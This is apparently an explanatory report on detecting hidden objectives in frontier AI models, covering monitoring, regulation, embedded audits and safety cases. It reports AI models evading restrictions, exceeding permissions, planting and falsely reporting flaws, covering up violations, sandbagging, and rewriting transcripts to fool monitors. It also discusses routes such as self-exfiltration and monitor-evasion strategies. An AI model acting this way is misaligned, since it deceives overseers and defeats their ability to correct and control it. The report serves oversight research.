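Henry is partly right to argue that the model seemed unreadable only because nobody had read its internals. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview shows that researchers can get useful evidence from activations in agents' sessions. But Anthropic studied selected sessions afterward, whereas this incident involved many agents working together over days. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in 2025 that most existing methods struggle with such complex behavior.

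### Monitoring models in use

Behavioral evidence revealed all of these incidents. Much of that evidence came from monitoring, which can cover far more activity than a test. Anthropic ran an automated monitor over records of internal use of Mythos Preview, and most of the behavior it found came from early versions of the model.

| Behavior | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions to complete a task | Under 0.01% of replies |
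| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of replies |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a flaw in software and then reporting it as a discovery | Under 0.0002% of replies |
| Putting confidential information on pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of replies |
| Covering up a violation | Under one in a million Claude Code transcripts |

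The monitor found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception. These rates count only detected behavior. If a monitor catches a share s of the real cases and reviewers confirm a rate d, the true rate is d/s, so a monitor that caught one cover-up in ten would understate the number of cover-ups tenfold.

Nobody can measure s directly in real use, because that would require knowing about the cases the monitor missed. Developers can instead test a monitor on past incidents or staged attacks. Past incidents probably make the monitor look better than it is, because they include only cases that someone noticed.

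A monitor that reads records afterward can't stop the behavior it finds. OpenAI's newer systems are meant to let people step in before an incident grows. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, the company describes internal monitoring in layers:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes.
- Layer 1 is a model that reviews activity.
- Layer 2 is an agent that investigates.
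- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.
- People then respond to what the system has found.

This order suits rare misbehavior because probes take little compute, so they can check a lot of traffic and leave fewer cases for slower checks. But if a later layer receives only what an earlier one flags, it can't catch what the earlier one missed. Three layers that each flag 95% of the real cases they receive would together flag 86%.

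*OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes a simpler monitor for internal coding agents, which OpenAI announced in March 2026, before the layered system. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, along with behavior they hadn't reported. Matching employee reports is a weak test, because employees are most likely to notice obvious problems, and it provides little evidence about a model that is trying to avoid detection. The newer program adds staged attacks, red-teaming of the monitors and audits of current internal traffic.

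In a passage that Henry quotes, OpenAI concluded that its current monitor of models' written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The estimate is plausible because agents discussed their plans in writing, but OpenAI had already studied the incident when it made the estimate. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the test continue after the June 27 alert.

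OpenAI is looking into alternatives that use activations because GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company as saying there is "real uncertainty" about whether such efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring, and argues that developers should already be less confident in monitoring.

Users' reactions are another source of evidence, and using them doesn't require access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI has had reasoning models read real conversations and look for signs that the assistant failed to help, including signs that users didn't recognize as complaints. This can uncover failures that no test designer anticipated. It works less well when an agent runs for days without a person watching, or when a deceived user leaves satisfied.

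## What outside auditors and regulators are able to examine

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from records that the developers chose to share. Outsiders can examine such records, or the models themselves, only if a law gives them that power or the developer agrees.

### What the EU and California require

The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model, including the test results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

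Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can use this power if the documents aren't enough to determine whether a developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That could include weights and activations, which aren't named. Under the Act's timetable, the power took effect on August 2, 2026.

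Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that the code calls for developers to minimize the risk of sandbagging during tests. Under the code, a company's in-house evaluators should also have the model's written reasoning and, as appropriate, its activations and gradients. So the European rules already provide for evidence from inside the model but mostly leave developers to collect it.

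California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

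| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | SB 53, large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Technical documentation, for the AI Office on request | A public safety framework and a public report on each new model |
| Test results | Evaluations that the developer runs and documents | Summaries of the developer's own risk assessments |
| Access to the model | The AI Office can request it | No such power |
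| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Neither law requires developers to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. SB 53 comes closest by requiring a framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. It also counts some cases of a model deceiving its developer as reportable incidents, but a developer can report only deception it has noticed.

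### A survey of 21 governance instruments

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, published in May 2026, compares such rules with what outsiders can check. Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu, who wrote it, work for Lexsi Labs, an AI assurance company that could benefit if regulators adopted the kind of evidence they recommend.

For each instrument, Seth and Sankarapu judged the level of access (A) that its accepted evidence assumes, using a scale based on Casper and colleagues' scale. They compared A with V, the highest level of access that outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument is green if V is at least as high as A. It is amber if V is lower but some form of controlled access could close the gap, and red if outsiders don't yet have the necessary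 access at scale.

Sixteen instruments received an amber rating and three received red, while a United Nations resolution was left unrated. The red ones are SB 53, the vetoed bill that preceded it, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Singapore's AI Verify received the best rating, between green and amber, because many of its claims concern things that tests can measure, such as demographic bias.

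Several of these ratings don't follow from the stated rule. Nine instruments assume only behavioral access, the lowest level on the scale, which evaluators already have. All nine should be green, but all except Singapore's are amber. SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber, though both have the same access code, behavioral plus documents. The survey's reason for the red rating is that tests and documents can't verify the claims SB 53 presumes, such as the absence of hidden objectives. That reason is about what the evidence can prove, not about access, and it would apply equally to Article 55.

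Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. SB 53 was one of the four, but they still wrongly write that it has no civil penalties. They rate the EU's Code of Practice as purely behavioral even though it mentions activations and gradients. V covers only voluntary agreements, so it leaves out what the AI Office can now request under Article 92.

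The survey also reads more into SB 53 than the law requires. The law requires developers to describe their risk assessments, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that these descriptions would be meaningful only if someone could establish that dangerous properties are absent. They acknowledge that a company can comply with a law even if nobody can verify the company's underlying claims.

These problems make the ratings a poor measure of the gap between what the law requires and what outsiders' access lets them verify, but the main argument doesn't depend on the ratings. A model that hides an objective during every test produces the same test record as a model without one, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem also implies. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioral evidence for claims about bias or robustness and for showing that a model has some ability, and reject it only as proof that hidden objectives or deception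 are absent.

### A proposal for evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim about a model, for instance that it reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with three kinds of evidence in addition to ordinary refusal rates:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.95;
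- an activation-patching experiment that identifies components whose removal makes the model refuse much less often, by at least 1.5 standard deviations;
- a comparison showing that this internal structure appeared during safety training and not before.

An independent body sets minimum requirements beforehand. A verifier then reruns the developer's code in secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed, using a fixed amount of computing, such as one day on a single high-end chip. The verifier publishes the outcome even if the results don't hold up.

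One objection is that white-box methods aren't reliable enough for a law to require them. In *AuditBench*, they added almost nothing on average to what an agent could find by chatting with a model. Seth and Sankarapu largely agree, so they want a voluntary pilot. They think the strongest objection is that a probe could pass every check without measuring anything that matters for safety, so regulators would only be replacing one kind of weak evidence with another. They answer that agreement among three kinds of evidence is more convincing than any one result. If the pilot fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

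Requiring agreement helps less if a developer can optimize for all three checks at once, and the paper warns that developers might train a model to have a structure that is easy to probe. The pilot is also limited to claims that a verifier can decide using a set of test cases. It could include the claim that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, but probably not the claim that it has no hidden objectives. The pilot could therefore make evidence about refusals more trustworthy, but it would not cover the claims that Seth and Sankarapu consider hardest to verify.

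Model size is also a problem. By one estimate, probes and some patching are feasible in secure hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but current secure hardware would slow the work too much for models with more than about 400 billion. Comparing a model before and after safety training also requires the earlier version, which companies may be reluctant to share.

### Levels of assurance for audits

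An audit can examine a company as well as a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check companies' safety and security claims using confidential information. Depending on the audit, this could include model internals, training processes, records of computing use and governance, and interviews with staff. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

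| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information; relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly covers one system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; covers risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
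| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The deception that AAL-4 addresses is a company misleading its auditors, as Volkswagen did. Ruling that out wouldn't rule out deception by the model, because a company can honestly report results that its model has distorted. An AAL-4 audit would show that the auditors had seen the same evidence as the company, but that evidence could still be inadequate.

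Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For example, conclusions about Claude Code could have lapsed when Anthropic changed the product's settings in spring 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining occasional deep reviews with continuous automated checks and new reviews after major releases or incidents.

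Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. All three have since agreed to work inside OpenAI.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could publish.

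In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face breach became public, leading AI companies promised outsiders much broader access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would begin work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the plan.

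| Assessor | Question | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behavior |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, which it examines with its own tools |
| METR | What misbehavior occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
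| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team plans to assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three are claims of absence. The third depends heavily on the fourth, since a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt.

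Transluce planned to start a six-week assessment with OpenAI in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. METR can choose what to look for within its training run, and has preliminarily agreed to a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

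OpenAI and the outside organizations share control over publication. Apollo Research plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has editorial control over its report, which is also subject to redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire intends to publish some findings.

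None of this amounts to what Altman promised, and Transluce says so about its own access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The notification rule could still discourage disclosures like the one that exposed Volkswagen, when an employee spoke to regulators against instructions.

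By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were disagreeing in public about what the pilot covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted it as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterization of the initial access and said talks were continuing. Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could draw some conclusions about the incentives in that part of training but very few about what models had done in internal use.

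### The case for deeper access

Some experiments are impossible with black-box access, which only lets auditors send prompts and read replies. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 to find out whether awareness of being tested affected its behavior. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with black-box access could not have measured these effects, because they could not have edited the model's reasoning.

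Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have models' full written reasoning, their activations, permission to fine-tune them, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer suppresses a model's awareness of tests in its own evaluations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, Apollo thinks outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo, like Lexsi Labs, has a commercial interest in this market, but the o3 experiment shows that black-box access does limit what auditors can learn.

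Access to a finished model also reveals little about how a company uses it. Apollo Research notes that many risks depend on procedures, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when they see worrying behavior. An auditor could have noticed the problems that led to the Hugging Face breach only with real-time access to OpenAI's internal tests and alerts.

### Security, confidentiality and independence

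Every additional person or system with access to the weights creates another way to steal them. Developers can reduce this risk by having auditors work on site, as Transluce will on devices that OpenAI provides, or by letting them run experiments without copying the model. Seth and Sankarapu point out a separate risk with tools that locate the components responsible for refusals, which is that an attacker could use the same techniques to disable those components.

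Confidentiality is hard to reconcile with assurance, which requires evidence that others can check. If an auditor publishes a conclusion but not the evidence for it, readers have to trust the auditor as well as the company. METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, for example, relied partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Giving auditors the right to describe redactions helps, because readers can at least learn that something important is missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, who could question the auditor's reasoning.

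Developers also have legitimate reasons to see a report early, such as fixing a security flaw before attackers learn about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. But an open-ended delay would be a problem, because a warning about a model loses much of its value once the company has replaced that model.

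Auditors are least independent when the company they audit chooses them, approves their staff, and can end the relationship. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Findings meant mainly for a developer's own researchers give outsiders less assurance, though that doesn't make Goodfire's findings wrong, and its work may well improve OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

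### Access without evidence

Even complete access only lets an auditor gather evidence. In the sandbagging game, a blue team with deception probes wrongly suspected all three benign models in the first phase. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff had more access than any outside assessor, and they let the test continue after a security tool flagged it. An auditor who sees the same alerts will do better only if they interpret them correctly and persuade someone to act.

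Seth and Sankarapu point out that white-box access to a model's weights doesn't remove superposition, so the features remain hard to separate. An auditor who searches the weights and finds no flaws still needs to show how often the same search finds flaws that are known to exist. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded work "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. In the OpenAI pilots, assessors can take disputes about access and redactions to the company's executives and a board committee, but this right does not itself give them the power to delay a training run or a release.

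## Combining the evidence in a safety case

People who decide whether to train or release a model have to weigh several kinds of evidence, such as passed tests, a clean search of the training data and an audit that found no problems. All of these could have missed the same flaw. In a safety case, the developer explains how the evidence fits together, so that critics can look for the weakest piece.

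A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are what the developer believes about the system, evidence is what people have observed or measured, and arguments explain why evidence or narrower claims support a broader claim. The developer starts with one broad claim and divides it until each part is narrow enough to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and defines a safety case as applying to a given context. A case for a chatbot that answers billing questions would therefore not cover the same model when it is used to write code.

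*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider the model safe.

### A case about hidden objectives

Suppose the broad claim is "this model has no hidden objective that would cause serious harm in this use". The claim is true if the model has no harmful objective, or if it has one but can't do serious harm with it in this use. The case below covers both.

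| Narrower claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The model and settings in use are the ones that investigators examined | Hashes of the weights, prompts and software | Inspection |
| Training did not reward a harmful objective | Review of data, training environments, rewards and transcripts | Inspection |
| The model showed no sign of one | Audits, replayed conversations, monitored trial use | Behavior |
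| Its activations showed no sign of one | Probes and descriptions of activations on chosen inputs | Inspection and behavior |
| It could not have hidden one from these checks | Tests of keeping secrets and of reasoning without writing it down | Limited capability |
| If it has one anyway, people or safeguards would stop it before it did serious harm | Tool permissions, staged attacks on monitors, tests of the model's ability to evade them | Inspection, behavior and limited capability |

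The claim that the model could not have hidden an objective matters more than its single row suggests. Without it, investigators would expect a clean audit from both a harmless model and a skilled deceiver. The claim is also hard to support because, as Mahran showed, tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability unless the model cooperated.

A safety case that needs many claims to be true also needs very high confidence in each one. If six independent claims must all be true and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all six are true is only 53%. To reach 99% overall, the developer would need 99.8% confidence in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) studied part of a cyberattack safety case that required independent claims to all hold. It conjectures that such high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about the future, and suggests looking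 at structures that support the same claim with several different arguments.

The case in the table is less fragile because containment is a fallback. Let a be the probability that the system in use is the one investigators examined, h the probability that it has a harmful objective despite the evidence, and c the probability that safeguards would contain such a model. If a is independent of the rest, the broad claim has a probability of at least

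a(1 − h(1 − c)).

With a = 99%, h = 10% and c = 80%, the result is 97%. But c must be estimated for a model that has already hidden its objective from the auditors, and such a model is probably better than average at evading monitors too. If c is only 50% for that model, the result falls to 94%.

### When two methods make the same mistakes

The same problem arises when a developer uses two methods to look for one flaw. Suppose each method misses the flaw 10% of the time. The chance that both miss it is

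P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did).

Suppose static inspection and behavioral testing each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of flaws escape both. If behavioral testing misses half of the flaws that inspection misses, 10% × 50% = 5% escape both. Behavioral testing has an overall miss rate of 10% in both cases, so evaluating it alone would not reveal the difference.

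Suppose 10% of models have the flaw, and each method misses it 10% of the time but never raises a false alarm. After one clean result, the probability of a flaw is 1.1%. A second clean result from the other method lowers it to 0.11% if the misses are independent, but only to 0.55% if the second method also misses half of the flawed models that the first missed.

Researchers could measure the overlap by running both methods on the same model organisms and counting the flaws that both miss. By the rule of three, showing that the joint miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 flawed models with no joint misses. *AuditBench* has 56, so even if no flaw there escaped both methods, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Its models also share 14 behaviors and two ways of implanting them, so they provide less evidence than 56 models with unrelated flaws would.

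### Multi-legged arguments

Safety engineers call separate lines of argument for the same claim "legs". In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analyzed how much confidence a second leg adds. They treated a leg as a combination of assumptions, evidence and reasoning, and measured confidence as the probability an expert assigns to the claim.

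Littlewood and Wright considered a safety system that should fail fewer than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One leg of the safety argument was a run of tests without a failure, which depended on the test oracle, the person or program that decides whether each output is correct. The other leg was a proof that the system met its specification, which depended on the specification being right. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assumed that a faulty oracle would never report a failure and that any system would pass a check against a faulty specification.

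In one calculation, either leg of the argument alone left the expert with 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%.

The remaining doubt depended heavily on whether the oracle and the specification were likely to be wrong together. In another calculation, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. The two legs left a doubt of 0.022% if the oracle was certain to be right whenever the specification was wrong, but 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if the oracle was certain to be wrong too.

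Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which adding a second leg reduced confidence, even though that leg was favorable and would have raised confidence if used alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

This happened because the expert in the example gave the system only about a 1% chance of being perfect, even if the specification was correct. A wrong specification, however, would let any system pass. The successful proof therefore raised the expert's probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believed that a wrong specification almost always came with a wrong oracle, so the clean tests became much weaker evidence.

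Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts have beliefs like these. Some of the numbers look unrealistic, such as the initial near certainty that the specification was correct. They found no case in which adding clean tests to a successful proof lowered confidence.

If every earlier model misbehaved occasionally in an audit and a new one gets a perfect score, the automated grader may have broken. If the same grader labeled the examples used to train a deception probe, the probe's clean result becomes less convincing too. The developer can check the grader by rerunning the audit on a model with a known flaw.

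### Shared causes of failure

Tests and probes use the same prompts, so both may miss a backdoor if none of those prompts contain its trigger. Their results are therefore not independent evidence, even though one is behavioral and the other internal. Reviewing the training data could still find the backdoor because it doesn't depend on those prompts.

Two methods can also rely on the same models to judge their results. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on the risks of misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that Claude models did much of the grading and monitoring. These models might have had the same blind spots as the model they judged, or even cooperated with it. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling or other methods that didn't use the models' scores. They found few important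 misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Anthropic also tested whether a Claude model acting as a monitor would overlook another copy's bad behavior, but another Claude model did most of the grading in that test.

The most damaging shared cause may be training against the detector. If a developer rewards a model for passing an audit or not triggering a monitor, the model may learn to pass without becoming safer. This can happen quickly. In Anthropic's tests of its training monitor, Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of cheating to make them look less suspicious. After one attempt, the monitor still detected every kind of cheating often enough to treat it as a severe issue. After up to ten rounds in which the model could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the kinds of cheating fell below that threshold.

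Anthropic says it doesn't train directly against its audits or monitors. When an audit uncovers a problem, researchers build a simple test that recreates it, try remedies against that test, and train on a third set of examples that resembles neither the audit nor the test. The original audit can then serve as a fresh check. However, a technical error gave the programs that assign rewards access to Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. That could have taught the model to leave evidence of misbehavior out of its reasoning, although Anthropic doesn't know whether it did. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so comparing Mythos Preview with those models might not reveal any effect.

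### Methods that strengthen each other

Methods can also provide more assurance together than separately when one changes what another can find. Testers can learn what to look for by reading training data. In Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty experiment, auditors found nothing until they had the politician's name, which they could have learned from a single poisoned training example.

Behavioral tests can also confirm a finding from static inspection. A phrase that a scanner reconstructs might be meaningless, but if the model misbehaves whenever testers enter it, anyone with access to the model can repeat the result without trusting the scanner. If the phrase has no effect, the testers have ruled out only that phrase.

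A third example is suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this works, it makes a behavioral test more informative, because the model has less chance to behave better in the test than in real use. It provides no evidence of safety by itself. Anthropic had no direct evidence that its version would reliably expose a model that misbehaved only in realistic situations, and it didn't use suppression in its most realistic audits.

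### Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its first assessment of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for later obligations. The report judged the risk from the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This later report considers separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether it would succeed despite monitoring and security.

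Anthropic found no hidden harmful goal, although the model sometimes broke rules to finish a task. The report considers three possible explanations:

- The model had no other dangerous tendencies.
- It had some and deliberately hid them.
- It had some, but the assessment never brought them out clearly enough for anyone to notice.

Anthropic argued against deliberate hiding by pointing to Mythos Preview's limited ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a secret side task, Mythos Preview completed the task unnoticed in about 3.8% of cases where it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. It also failed to protect a secret password reliably through long conversations. But it could probably tell that these were tests, and Anthropic had not trained it on the tasks to bring out its full ability. In another test, the model deliberately submitted a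 worse result to look less suspicious. Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely but could not rule it out.

Anthropic relied mostly on monitored use by its own staff in case the assessment had missed something. Such use covers real work, but not situations that have yet to arise. In one exercise, the company trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions. The alignment audit missed this behavior, although audits had caught the flawed models in the three earlier exercises. The monitor for deployed models caught the behavior, and the training monitor flagged the data that had taught it. Developers combine methods in the hope that their blind spots will differ, as they did here.

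A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitors and found serious weaknesses. The best strategy reduced detection to about 0%. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was unlikely to find such a strategy without knowing the monitors' weaknesses or getting feedback on its attempts. When researchers asked the model to guess the main weaknesses, it didn't name them.

Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would probably give the monitors more than one chance. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to attack and takes each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

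np(1 − p)^(n−1).

If a model has n opportunities to attack and attacks with probability p at each, its chance of attacking exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, and approaches 1/e, or 37%, as n grows. Even a model that chose the ideal rate would therefore have about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice. The calculation assumes that the model decides independently each time. It also provides little assurance when one attack could do irreversible damage, and Anthropic doesn't rely on it for attacks that would change weights or prompts to prevent later attacks.

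The report then rates the factors that reduce risk on six routes to serious harm. The table leaves out several factors that appear on only one or two routes.

| Route to harm | Model unlikely to try | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, many times | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting backdoors in code | Moderate | Moderate |
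| Poisoning future models' training data | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside server | Moderate | Weak |
| Running an unauthorized copy inside Anthropic | Weak | Weak |

Anthropic rates none of the report's factors above "moderate". Several moderate barriers can together make the risk very low if they fail independently, but Anthropic doesn't quantify the ratings or how much the failures overlap. The arguments that the audit would have exposed a hidden goal and that the monitors would catch an attack both depend on the model being bad at acting covertly, so both are weaker if Anthropic has underestimated that ability.

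### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four separate arguments support it:

| Source of the argument | Unnoticed pervasive misalignment is |
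|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with deliberately adversarial training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

This is a multi-legged argument, since the four legs together support the conclusion more strongly than any one does alone. How much more depends on what the legs have in common. In the April report, the lessons from earlier models and the audit both relied on models being unable to hide a goal consistently. The August report's first limitation is that models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. Others include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that abilities may change suddenly with scale.

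*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

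METR's agreement therefore gives little support to several legs of Anthropic's argument. It also adds less than a separate investigation would. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. A second group reading the same evidence can catch faulty reasoning, and these reviewers did challenge Anthropic's reasoning, but they could not discover what the company's tests had missed.

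An argument from limited ability also stops holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for research ability. Crossing it wouldn't show that the models could hide a goal, but it would be a reason to measure their covert abilities again soon.

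### Safety cases during training

Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview deals mainly with a model already in use inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This requirement would cover unreleased models, such as the research prototype in the Hugging Face breach. It would also make the developer's task harder, because the model keeps changing during training and evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

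OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges as models become more capable. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described successive layers of protection: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards after release.

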